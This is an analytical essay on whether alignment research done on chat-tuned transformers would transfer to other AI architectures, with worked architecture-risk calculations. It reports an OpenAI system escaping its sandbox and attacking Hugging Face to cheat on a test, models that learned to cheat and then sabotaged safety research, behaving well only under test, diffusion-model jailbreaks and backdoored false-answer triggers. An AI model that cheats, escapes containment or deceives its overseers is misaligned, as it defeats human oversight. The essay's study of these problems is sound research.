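In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides who is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based their case on an argument from computational complexity theory that makes no reference to neural networks. If both sides argue perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle much harder questions than the judge could alone.

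The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was a small image network that could see only six pixels of a digit. With six pixels chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. In the debate version, one player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge picked the right digit 88.9% of the time. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and only two in the second.

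Debate didn't work immediately when researchers moved it to language. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue about the answers to reading-comprehension questions in one or two turns, which did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports a better result with questions from the same set. Judges who heard a debate were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for those who heard one expert argue for a single answer. These judges could not read the story at all, but they could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reports that training language models to do the arguing made judges more accurate.

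The idea of debate survived the change of system, but researchers still had to find out how long a debate should last and how much the judge should know. They couldn't have learned either from the experiment with digits.

Research on circuits began with image classifiers. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI traced how a network called InceptionV1 builds a car detector out of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. They also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and others later moved to Anthropic and began analyzing small transformers. They had to work out new mathematics for attention layers, which InceptionV1 doesn't have, and their findings included the induction head. Neurons with several meanings also appear in language models, and they are the main reason researchers use sparse autoencoders, which separate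 those meanings.

### Gridworlds and side-effect penalties

Other work from the same period has much less to do with today's systems. DeepMind's 2017 paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* presents eight tiny worlds in which an agent moves around a grid. Each is meant to provoke one kind of unsafe behaviour. The agent receives a reward, and a separate measure that it can't see records whether it behaved as its designers wanted. In one world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. In another, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut, but is only there some of the time.

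Side-effect penalties were a proposed solution to problems like the box. In a method that Alex Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, the agent keeps track of N extra goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well it could pursue goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is then reduced by

(λ / N) · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every goal that requires moving it again, so the penalty is large. Walking round the box changes very little.

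The calculation needs an action that counts as doing nothing, and an estimate of how well the agent could pursue each goal from any situation. In a gridworld, the do-nothing action is given and the estimates are easy. But if a coding agent is halfway through moving a database, doing nothing may be the most destructive option, and nobody can estimate how well an agent could pursue each goal from every situation on the whole internet. Language models also made the original problem less urgent. A chatbot controlling a cleaning robot wouldn't need a special penalty to learn that people dislike broken vases, because it could learn that from the many things people have written about it.

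However, the behaviour that gridworlds tested for has come back in much more serious forms. Tim Hua, an alignment researcher, describes an OpenAI system that escaped from its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test of its hacking ability. The gridworld with the part-time supervisor tested for an early version of a current worry, that models behave well only when they suspect a test. The questions were good, though the old code is of no use for studying either problem now.

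The older methods may also become useful again. Byrnes expects powerful AI to rely much more on reinforcement learning than chatbots do. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he notes that people working on language models now mock the 2010s worry about AI that follows instructions literally and without common sense. He expects such failures to return with the next paradigm. If so, side-effect penalties might suit the next kind of system better than they suit language models.

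### Why some work carried over

The methods that survive a change of system require little of it. RLHF needs outputs that people can compare and a way to train towards a score. Circuit research needs a network whose internal activity can be recorded. Side-effect penalties, by contrast, need a small world that researchers can describe completely, and language models don't operate in one.

Money and effort probably mattered as well. RLHF made products better, so companies had a reason to pay for it, whereas few customers ask for a more cautious agent. Its developers also meant to use it on language. Ziegler and colleagues thought language was the key to making it practical, because people so often express their values in words. A method has a good chance of transferring if some of its inventors spend two years adapting it to a new system. We know much less about whether the methods that nobody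 tried to adapt would have transferred.

This history makes transfer look easier than it was, because we remember the projects that transferred. RLHF, debate and circuit research might be three successes out of six projects or out of sixty, and nobody kept count. A list written before the change is a fairer place to start. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, lists five problems: side effects, reward hacking, oversight of behaviour that takes a lot of effort to check, safe exploration and robustness to unfamiliar situations.

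All five are still problems for AI agents. Reward hacking and oversight have become large areas of language-model research, and much of the work on robustness is now about jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Far fewer people work on the methods the paper suggested for side effects and safe exploration. This is a rough judgement, but it suggests that the problems have stayed relevant longer than the methods, which fits Christiano's argument that his work would keep some of its value even if the prosaic bet failed.

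### Trying language-model methods on other designs

Researchers can also test transfer directly by applying a method developed on transformers to another kind of network. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose did this in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), using the recurrent networks Mamba and RWKV. These networks carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, instead of looking back over the text with attention.

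One of the methods was steering. A researcher records a network's internal activity on two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v, and adds some multiple of it to the activity h while the network writes:

h ← h + αv

This should shift the output towards the first set. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer to show what the network would predict if it stopped there. The third test used models that had learned to give false answers whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt. It checked whether a simple probe could still find the true answer inside the network. Most of these techniques worked on the recurrent networks, and the fixed-size summary made it possible to improve some of them.

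Later work on Mamba was also encouraging. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), by Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, found that a technique for changing individual facts in a transformer could also insert facts into Mamba. Mamba has no attention and therefore no induction heads, but it has circuitry that does the same job. According to *Towards Universality* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, the main difference is that Mamba stores information about a token one position late. Knowing from transformers what to look for must have helped the researchers.

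Safety training has worked less well on diffusion language models such as LLaDA. A chatbot learns to refuse mostly by learning how to begin a refusal, and the rest of the answer usually follows. A diffusion model may generate the middle of its answer first. *The Devil behind the Mask* (Wen et al., July 2025) described an attack that exploited this weakness and nearly always succeeded against some models.

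About two months later, another group published A2D, a defence that trains models to stop wherever harmful content appears, regardless of the order in which the text is produced. It reduced the attack's success rate from over 80% to 1.3% for LLaDA and to zero for a model called Dream. In 2026, *A Fragile Guardrail* reported that diffusion models resist many jailbreaks written for ordinary chatbots, because repeated revision tends to remove unsafe text, but that a fairly simple change to the prompt can defeat this protection.

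Changing the order in which text is generated was enough to create a serious vulnerability in LLaDA's safety training, even though most of the six assumptions in the language-model bet still held. The repair was quick, but it depended on someone finding the vulnerability while the models were too weak to do much damage.

The broadest comparison is *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026), which tested 32 open models from 13 families on five sets of harmful requests, using several kinds of attack. It scored each model by averaging its worst results on the five sets. The three safest models were OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, which has hybrid attention.

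The ranking doesn't show that hybrid attention makes a model safer. The Instruct version of Qwen3-Next, built on the same base model but trained to answer without long reasoning, did much worse, and several smaller models of conventional design beat it. Li and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of architecture, because developers differ in their safety data and the effort they put into safety. A safety model from Alibaba, which also makes Qwen3-Next, graded the answers, though there is no sign that its grades were biased towards Alibaba's own models.

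Training could make a bigger difference than the design of the network. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama-3.1-70B to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model, without changing the network's structure. On one set of requests, under one kind of attack, the original Llama gave harmful answers 7.9% of the time, and DeepSeek's version did so 58.6% of the time.

Mamba, LLaDA and Qwen3-Next all learned from human text, so these experiments provide little evidence about systems that didn't. AlphaZero is more useful here because it never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used simple probes to look for human chess concepts in its network and found many. This is evidence for transfer, but chess is an easy case. People and AlphaZero play by the same rules, and the researchers knew from centuries of chess writing which concepts to look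 for. There is no such literature on how an artificial agent might plan to deceive its developers.

### The case that most work would transfer directly

Hua made the fullest argument for transfer in early 2026, in the Alignment Forum post that proposed the broad definition of a language model. Hua considers the case where the first AI capable of taking over doesn't meet even that definition, and assumes that it will be at least as capable as current language models but not wildly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things. Under those assumptions, Hua was surprised by how much research seemed likely to carry over.

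Behavioural tests carry over most easily. A test for dangerous abilities, or for a tendency to scheme, measures only what a system does, so Hua thinks developers could run it on a different kind of AI without modification. The same goes for automated auditors such as Petri, which probe a model for bad behaviour. This seems right for any system that can hold a conversation and use a computer. But Petri couldn't audit V-JEPA 2, which predicts video, so the claim depends heavily on the new system being able to use language well.

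For interpretability, Hua relies mainly on methods that break a network's activity into a few active parts. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds the activity h from a list of directions dᵢ:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

For any one input, most of the strengths fᵢ should be zero. Hua gives three reasons to expect this to work in other systems. First, a general AI needs only a little of its knowledge at any moment. Second, in any network, a few active parts are easier to follow than thousands. Third, different AIs may learn similar representations of the world, in which case researchers could translate an unfamiliar system's internal states into those of a language model they already understand.

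Some of the field's technical lessons really are independent of the transformer. To keep most strengths at zero, early autoencoders added a penalty of λ for each unit of strength. Suppose one direction of length 1 is active with a true strength of 3. Training then minimises

(3 − f)² + λf

and the minimum is at f = 3 − λ/2. If λ is 1, the autoencoder reports 2.5 instead of 3. This error, called shrinkage, would appear in any network. So would the benefit of the usual remedy, the JumpReLU autoencoder, which charges a fixed price for each active direction however strong it is.

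A method can transfer without being very useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on practical tasks, and made them a lower priority. The idea that different AIs learn similar representations is still a hypothesis. The results on Mamba support it, but Mamba was trained on the same sort of text as the transformers.

Hua also expects researchers to be able to repeat most experiments on model organisms, which are models deliberately made misaligned for study. They could give a new kind of AI a hidden objective and ask teams to find it, as in the auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe. They might even reuse the same programming tasks to see what happens when the new AI learns to cheat. AI assistants would do most of the rerunning. Hua says only that transfer seems plausible for honesty training, such as teaching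 a model to confess at the end of a conversation to anything it did wrong.

Hua concedes that research on written reasoning would transfer badly, since another system might not write out its reasoning. Some methods might also break if the AI used memory in an unusual way. But Hua looked through recent papers from Anthropic and from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and thought most of the ones that weren't about written reasoning could be repeated on other systems.

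### Whether other systems would generalise in the same way

Hua's more fundamental concern is that an experiment repeated on a new kind of system may give a different answer. Behavioural tests work because a model that flatters people in a test usually flatters them elsewhere. Language models generalise this way, but another kind of AI might not. A test could run perfectly on the new system without predicting anything about its later behaviour. Model organisms have a similar weakness, because misbehaviour that researchers train into a model may differ from the kind that arises by accident, and the difference could be larger in an unfamiliar system.

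In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it went on cheating, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the finding should make everyone more inclined to believe that alignment is solvable, but draws a less optimistic conclusion about AI in general.

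That caution seems justified. The most natural explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat are bad in other ways too, and then behaved like one of them. An agent trained only on simulated games wouldn't have learned this. It might cheat without becoming any more hostile, and telling it that cheating was fine would do nothing. Researchers could learn something important by rerunning the experiment on such an agent, but they couldn't assume that the old remedy would work.

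How bad this is depends on how suddenly the new system arrives. A commenter on Hua's post expects the border between language models and other AI to be fuzzy, because developers can add new kinds of layers to an existing network and gradually phase out the old ones. Researchers could then rerun their tests after each step and notice when the results changed. They would have much less warning if a small team built a brain-like AGI from scratch.

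A different objection is that researchers are studying the wrong level of the system. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compares this to trying to prepare for modern cyberattacks by studying how 1960s transistors failed. Engineers fixed most of those faults in the transistor or just above it, and attackers targeted other parts of the system. Future AI may likewise combine many models with ordinary software that checks their work. The reply is that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment are likely to arise inside the parts nobody understands, and that much of today's research should apply to any deep network trained by gradient descent. The comparison also leaves out that a misaligned model, unlike a transistor, might try to get around the error checks.

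Another comment on Hua's post makes a more general case for transfer. Its writer argues that many prosaic lines of research assume only that the AI learns, though monitoring written reasoning does require a language model. AI control, which tries to keep a system from doing harm even if it wants to, often assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer. For example, a company rule that no AI may change important code without a review would make as much sense for a brain-like AGI as for Claude. The reviewers would still have to recognise harmful changes, which gets harder as the AI gets cleverer.

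The comment's writer was probably Rohin Shah, who posted Google DeepMind's safety paper on LessWrong in April 2025. The comment says that "our approach" took the paradigm to be learning and search, which is how Shah and colleagues define it in the paper. They also warned that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate under a new paradigm. This doesn't contradict the comment, because the warning is about a world without learning and search as they define them, while the comment is about AI that still learns but isn't a language model.

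Alignment work on language models might also be useful indirectly, if those models help to build or supervise whatever comes next. A trusted model could monitor the new system, search its training data for problems and do much of the research on aligning it. Hua points out that such a model would have to do more than avoid scheming. It would also have to try its best on questions where nobody can easily check the answer, and admit when it had failed to align its successor. The same model could also speed up the development of the new system, so alignment researchers might have better tools but less time to use them. The argument also assumes that people would wait for the safety work. If well-behaved language models can't persuade or help anyone to slow down, somebody may use them to build a more dangerous kind of AI before working out how to align it.

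## Calculating the architecture risk of each bet

How much a research project stands to lose from a change of system depends on how likely each kind of future system is, and on how much of the project would still work on it. Let pᵢ be the probability that powerful AI turns out to be system i. Let tᵢ be the project's transfer to that system, meaning the share of its value that it would keep there. For the system the project assumed, t is 1, and for a system on which the work would be useless, t is 0. Then

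architecture risk = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢtᵢ

If a project has an architecture risk of 30%, its expected value is 30% lower than it would be if its assumption were certain to hold.

Under strict definitions, the language-model bet can't be more likely to come true than the prosaic bet, because a chat-tuned transformer much like today's is one kind of prosaic system. If nothing transferred when a bet failed, the risk would be 1 − p, and the language-model bet would always be at least as risky. But something usually transfers, so a particular language-model project can be more or less risky than a prosaic one.

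### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented, though their order roughly fits the evidence on transfer. An altered language model might have a lot of recurrent depth or keep learning after release. Other deep learning includes descendants of AlphaZero and systems that learn mainly from video.

| Kind of system | Probability | Transfer of a project on written reasoning | Transfer of interpretability | Transfer of a general oversight method |
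|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned transformer | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered language model | 20% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Other deep learning | 20% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| System that needs new ideas | 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Architecture risk | | 46% | 27% | 7% |

For the project on written reasoning, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.54, so the risk is 46%. All three projects work on today's language models, but they differ greatly in how much they would lose if those models were replaced by something else.

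On these numbers the prosaic bet has a 90% chance of coming true, but a project that fits it well can still be very risky. Side-effect penalties, which researchers designed for agents that learn by trial and error in small worlds, are an example. If their transfer is 1 to other deep learning, 0.2 to either kind of language model and 0.3 to a system that needs new ideas, the sum is 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.37. The risk is therefore 63%, well above that of the project on written reasoning. A project within a broad bet is low-risk only if it works on most of the systems that the bet covers.

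Few projects depend on all six assumptions of the language-model bet. If each assumption had an independent 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only 53% of the time. A project that needed just two of them would have both 81% of the time. In practice the assumptions tend to fail together (an agent that learned by reinforcement first would probably also lack the assistant character), so the chance that all six hold is higher than multiplying the individual chances would give.

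The 46% risk for written reasoning is probably too low. It is based on the assumption that a chat-tuned transformer will always reason in readable text, but its reasoning can become less readable without any change of design. If there is a 40% chance of that, and work on written reasoning is then worthless, the top row of the table contributes 0.3 instead of 0.5 and the risk rises to 66%.

A method with lower architecture risk can still have less value, because methods that work on many systems often ignore the details of each, which can make them weaker on all of them. Suppose the general oversight method is worth 0.8 times as much as interpretability on a chat-tuned transformer. Its expected value is then 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.74, just above the 0.73 for interpretability, even though its risk is about a quarter as large. Work on written reasoning would match interpretability if it were worth 0.73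 / 0.54 ≈ 1.35 times as much when its assumption holds, which is plausible for a method that people can already test on real agents.

### What it would be worth to know in advance

Christiano's claim that knowing the right system in advance speeds up the work by at most one over the probability of the likeliest case comes from the same kind of sum. Take the situation least favourable to starting early, in which every possible system needs a completely different approach and nothing transfers. An hour spent on the right approach is worth v. A researcher who knows which system is coming gets v from every hour, while one who doesn't know can work on the likeliest system, whose probability is p_max, and get p_max·v on average. The ratio is

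v / (p_max · v) = 1 / p_max

If the most likely case has a probability of 50%, knowing in advance what powerful AI will be can at most double the value of an hour of work. The advantage is smaller if some of the work transfers to other cases. A project with architecture risk R keeps 1 − R of its value on average, so knowing the answer can improve on it by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − R), which is about 1.4 for interpretability in the table.

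This result is reassuring for anyone who wants to start now, but it is an average, so a researcher who picks the most likely system and is wrong may have wasted the whole effort. It also applies to one researcher's next hour, not to a whole field. If a field divided its effort among the four systems in proportion to their probabilities, the expected share spent on the right one would be 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34, and knowing the right system in advance would make the field's work almost three times as useful. A field may still be right to spread its effort, since the thousandth person working on one system probably adds less than the tenth person working on another.

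The derivation also assumes that an hour is worth the same whichever system arrives. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a system that is fairly easy to align, where an hour is worth 1, and a 10% chance of a treacherous one, where an hour is worth 9. A researcher who doesn't know which system will arrive gets an average of 0.9 per hour from preparing for either one. A researcher who knows gets an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Knowing therefore doubles the value of an hour, which exceeds the 1 / p_max limit of 1.11.

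Finally, the true case has to be on the list. Christiano could assume this because he was writing about the unknown details of prosaic AGI, which by definition has no unknown unknowns, but it can't be assumed for powerful AI in general. If prosaic AGI has only a 10% chance, and its most likely version accounts for half of that, p_max is 5% and the limit is a factor of 20. Christiano had other reasons to concentrate on the prosaic case at such odds, but the one-over-p argument would have given little support for doing so.

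### What the age of an idea suggests

The probabilities in the table have to come from somewhere. One crude source is Scott Alexander's essay on new paradigms, from May 2026, in which Astral Codex Ten applies a version of Lindy's law, the idea that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer. On this rule, an idea of age a will have an equally important successor within t years with probability

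t / (a + t)

Suppose we come across something at a random moment in its life, when it is a years old and will last T years in total. The fraction of its life that has passed, a / T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It survives another t years if T is at least a + t, which means that a / T is at most a / (a + t). The chance of that is a / (a + t), so the chance that it ends within t years is t / (a + t).

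For the four most recent landmarks on Alexander's list, the rule gives these chances of an equally important new idea:

| Idea | Age in 2026 | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 16 | 11% | 24% | 48% |
| Transformer | 9 | 18% | 36% | 63% |
| Chat-tuning | 4 | 33% | 56% | 79% |
| Written reasoning | 2 | 50% | 71% | 88% |

The language-model bet depends on the younger ideas and the prosaic bet mostly on the oldest, so the rule gives the prosaic bet a lower architecture risk over any period. The risk also grows with time, so somebody who expects transformative AI in two years has much less reason to worry about a change of system than somebody who expects it in 15.

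The rule has a serious flaw, which the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age*. It is true that half of all things, seen at a random moment, are less than halfway through their lives. But once we know how old a particular thing is, what matters is how long such things usually last. Writing Π(x) for the chance, judged beforehand, that something of this kind lasts at least x years, the chance that it lasts another t is

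Π(a + t) / Π(a)

This agrees with the age rule only if Π(x) shrinks in proportion to 1 / x. It clearly doesn't for people, since an 80-year-old would then have an even chance of reaching 160. Caves also discusses a prediction from 1996, when J. Richard Gott, the astrophysicist who made the rule famous, applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917. The rule gave them about a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming instead that 30 clubs had equal chances each year gives 1 − (29/30)⁹ ≈ 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One result proves little, but the second estimate used something known about baseball. Caves concludes that the age rule is suitable only for things with no identifiable time scale.

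AI research may well have one. Three of the ideas on Alexander's list arrived in the 16 years after modern deep learning. If such ideas kept coming at that average rate, at random times, the chance of at least one more within five years would be

1 − e^(−5 × 3/16) ≈ 61%

which is not far from the 71% for an idea as important as written reasoning. This is only a weak check, because both estimates use the same list, and people who draw up such lists tend to include smaller steps the closer they get to the present. Alexander expects new ideas to come faster than the rule predicts, since the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI will soon be contributing too.

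A more important objection is that a new idea may add to the old one without replacing it. Chat-tuning and chain of thought were added to the transformer without displacing it or each other, and Claude uses all three. New ideas do sometimes replace old ones, as the transformer largely replaced recurrent networks for language. If one new idea in three makes written reasoning useless, the 71% falls to about 24%. The age rule is a useful corrective for anyone who treats a two-year-old technique as permanent, but we can't use it to decide whether the 50% in the top row should be 30% or 70%.

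### Evidence about money, chips and brains

Google DeepMind's case that the current paradigm will continue should raise the probability of the first three rows in the table. Shah and colleagues argue that a rival paradigm would struggle to catch up because the current one has a head start. They add that companies have built their infrastructure for today's methods, so a rival paradigm couldn't use it as efficiently, and a company that switched would risk being left with expensive assets it couldn't fully use. The cost of training a leading system grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, so these investments are very large.

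The argument depends on the assumption that a rival would need similar resources. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI could be trained from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that getting from a seemingly irrelevant version to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of work. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford to build it, and a head start in chips would hardly matter. He doesn't defend the computing estimate there, and it rests on his views about what the brain calculates, which is unsettled.

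Byrnes has better evidence that a new paradigm exists at all. The human cortex contains about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers, with nobody to teach them. So some algorithm can do all of that, and neuroscientists don't agree on how it works.

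This shows fairly convincingly that something is left to discover, but p depends on what arrives first. On that question, Byrnes relies on his belief that language models will never do certain things, such as found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He states this belief in *Foom & Doom 1* without arguing for it, and expects us to find out fairly soon whether he is right.

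Byrnes also addressed the objection that somebody would already have found a much better paradigm if one existed. He conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but noted that it took a surprisingly long time for anybody to put wheels on suitcases. His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. He suggested that the proof might be elegant and just very hard to find.

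### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

People proved few of the year's famous theorems unaided. By early August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems. One solution gave the first example of a non-sofic group, and Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, considered the existence of such a group one of the most important open questions in group theory. He thought language models still didn't seem better than all humans at all of mathematics, because with their speed they would then have produced much more of a flood. Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. The flood came the following month, when OpenAI released 372 papers of AI results, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*.

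On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. In August, the company had reported that Claude couldn't settle the hypothesis but had found a new related result by chance. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge describes steering the work towards a promising simple case, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a week earlier, forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035, though some of those forecasts were probably out of date.

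Byrnes's comparison still partly holds. People did fail for 167 years to find a proof that existed all along, so the idea of an undiscovered learning algorithm is no more absurd than before. But a language model helped to find the proof, which is awkward for the larger argument he was using the comparison to support. The model's role also fits badly with his estimate that 99% of what makes a language model impressive is that a person would have written the same thing, because no person had come close to writing this proof.

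In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that people are reading far too much into the result. A brilliant mathematician guided the work for months. Claude also had Lean to check its steps and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics to build on, and nothing similar exists for medicine or business. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess.

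The comparison with Deep Blue is unfair because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers letters. The point about checking is much stronger, since proofs are ideal for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts much the same premise, but he expects the methods to extend to anything people can definitely test, including, alarmingly, making AI better at making AI.

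The disagreement is about how much more we should expect such proofs if language models are on course to become transformative AI than if they aren't. Call that ratio L. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

new odds = old odds × L

The table gives the two kinds of language model a combined probability of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If L is 3, the odds become 7 to 1 and the probability rises to about 88%. If Marcus is right that mathematics is a special case, L might be 1.2, and the probability rises only to 74%. A probability between these seems reasonable, probably nearer 88% for systems whose main job is research that a computer can check.

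Even the larger change lowers the risk to alignment projects less than one might expect. If the rows keep their proportions within each group, the risk for interpretability falls from 27% to 16%, but the risk for written reasoning falls only from 46% to about 33%. Altered language models account for 20 of those remaining percentage points, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence about whether the next Claude will reason in readable text.

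Success in mathematics may even raise the probability of a new paradigm, because a system that can find a proof people missed for 167 years might also find a learning algorithm they have missed. Byrnes doubts that language models will make that discovery, and expects them to help researchers as earlier tools did. That prediction was easier to defend in 2025. If he is wrong, today's systems could briefly be the most capable AI and then design their own replacement.

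Byrnes has since argued more narrowly, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), that a model can't pick up the ability to keep learning by imitating people who have it. He leaves open whether developers could supply that ability with an extra training loop that gathers new data and updates the weights. If they could, the result would be an altered language model, not a system that needs new ideas. For interpretability, the transfer would be 0.7 to an altered language model and 0.1 to a system that needs new ideas.

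### False assurance, and choices that change the odds

A project can also do harm on the wrong system, which makes its transfer negative. For example, an audit can go out of date because the model keeps learning after release, a problem that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). A company that relied on a clean result might release something it would otherwise have held back. Suppose an audit has a transfer of 1 to a chat-tuned transformer, −0.5 to an altered language model, and 0 to everything else. Its expected value is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so its architecture risk is 60%. If the audit were merely useless on the altered language model, the risk would be 50%.

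Byrnes expects the new paradigm to bring a "shocking phase shift in the difficulty of technical alignment", with systems much more prone to scheming. In that case a long record of well-behaved language models would be most misleading just when people most needed a warning. The formula would also have to count dangerous futures more heavily. With a weight wᵢ for how much good alignment work could do in each future, it becomes

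1 − Σᵢ pᵢwᵢtᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ

If other deep learning is given twice the weight of a language model, and a system that needs new ideas four times the weight, the risk rises from 27% to 44% for interpretability and from 7% to 16% for the general oversight method. The gap between them widens from 20 to 28 percentage points, which strengthens the case for the general oversight method.

The other difficulty is that p isn't fixed. Researchers who show that written reasoning is useful for catching misbehaviour give developers a reason to keep it readable, which makes the researchers' own assumption more likely to hold. *When capabilities work is the safe bet*, a LessWrong post, goes much further and argues that if language models are unusually easy to align, a safety-minded researcher might do more good by helping them reach superintelligence first than by making them safer.

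The arithmetic is simple enough. Let q be the chance that the first superintelligence is a language model, d₁ the chance of catastrophe if it is, and d₂ the chance if it isn't. The total risk is

q·d₁ + (1 − q)·d₂

With invented values of q = 50%, d₁ = 20% and d₂ = 80%, the total is 50%. Safety work that cuts d₁ by a tenth lowers it to 49%. Capabilities work that raises q by a tenth, to 55%, lowers it to 47%. Safety work on the other systems, which is roughly what Byrnes does, would lower it to 46% if it cut d₂ by a tenth.

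The post warns that its numbers shouldn't be taken seriously, and that some of these changes may be harder to make than others. Many people are already trying to make language models more powerful, so one more is unlikely to shift q by much. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety work. In this example, if having less time raised d₁ from 20% to just over 25%, that would erase the whole benefit.

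## Where the two bets are confused

An estimate of architecture risk is only useful if everyone means the same kind of system. Many arguments about alignment use evidence about chat-tuned language models to support claims about AI in general, or the reverse. Words such as "alignment" and "prosaic" make this switch easy to miss.

### "Prosaic alignment" as a name for work on chatbots

Researchers first used "alignment" for a hard problem about systems nobody had built: how to make an AI whose aims match people's so well that they can safely hand decisions over to it. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher who works on existential risk from AI, many other AI researchers found the problem silly until GPT-3 came out in 2020. GPT-3 predicted text and didn't follow instructions. Someone who typed "Strawberry -> Fraise", "Orange -> Orange" and "Apple ->" could expect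 "Pomme" back, so the model could evidently translate, but users had to set up a pattern like this to get a translation. Companies gave the name "alignment" to the further training that turned such a model into an assistant.

The meaning of "alignment" began to drift before ChatGPT. OpenAI described models in these terms in its 2021 paper on the coding model Codex, and again when it released InstructGPT in January 2022. Some alignment researchers complained at the time. By 2025, *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* was calling alignment "a crucial step in the language model training pipeline", and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* defined it as guiding language models to behave in accordance with human values and goals. The textbook also mentions that RLHF, the best-known solution, began as a method for sequential decisions in general, so its definition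 of alignment is narrower than RLHF's original scope.

The people who run a step in a pipeline can report when it's done, but nobody can report that the original alignment problem is solved, partly because they would also have to show that they had succeeded. The essay calls this second task the assurance problem and suggests it may be much harder than alignment itself. Developers train a model by rewarding certain behavior, without ever writing down its goals, so they can't easily look them up afterwards.

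The meaning of "prosaic" has shifted in the same way. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used*, which LessWrong readers were discussing after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, applies the word to RLHF and similar ways of training language models. The post suggests that fine-tuning strengthens whatever in the model produced the answers people liked. It therefore proposes that developers prompt a model to play a kind character before they reward its answers, while it is still too simple to give good answers for strategic reasons. They could then train it on mathematics without losing the kindness. A commenter doubts that the model's idea of kindness is the right one, since many imitations of kindness would produce the same answers in training.

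It's an interesting proposal, but a reader could easily draw too much from the title:

1. Prosaic approaches could produce a robustly aligned AI.
2. If deep learning leads to powerful AI, that AI will be prosaic.
3. So these approaches could align it.

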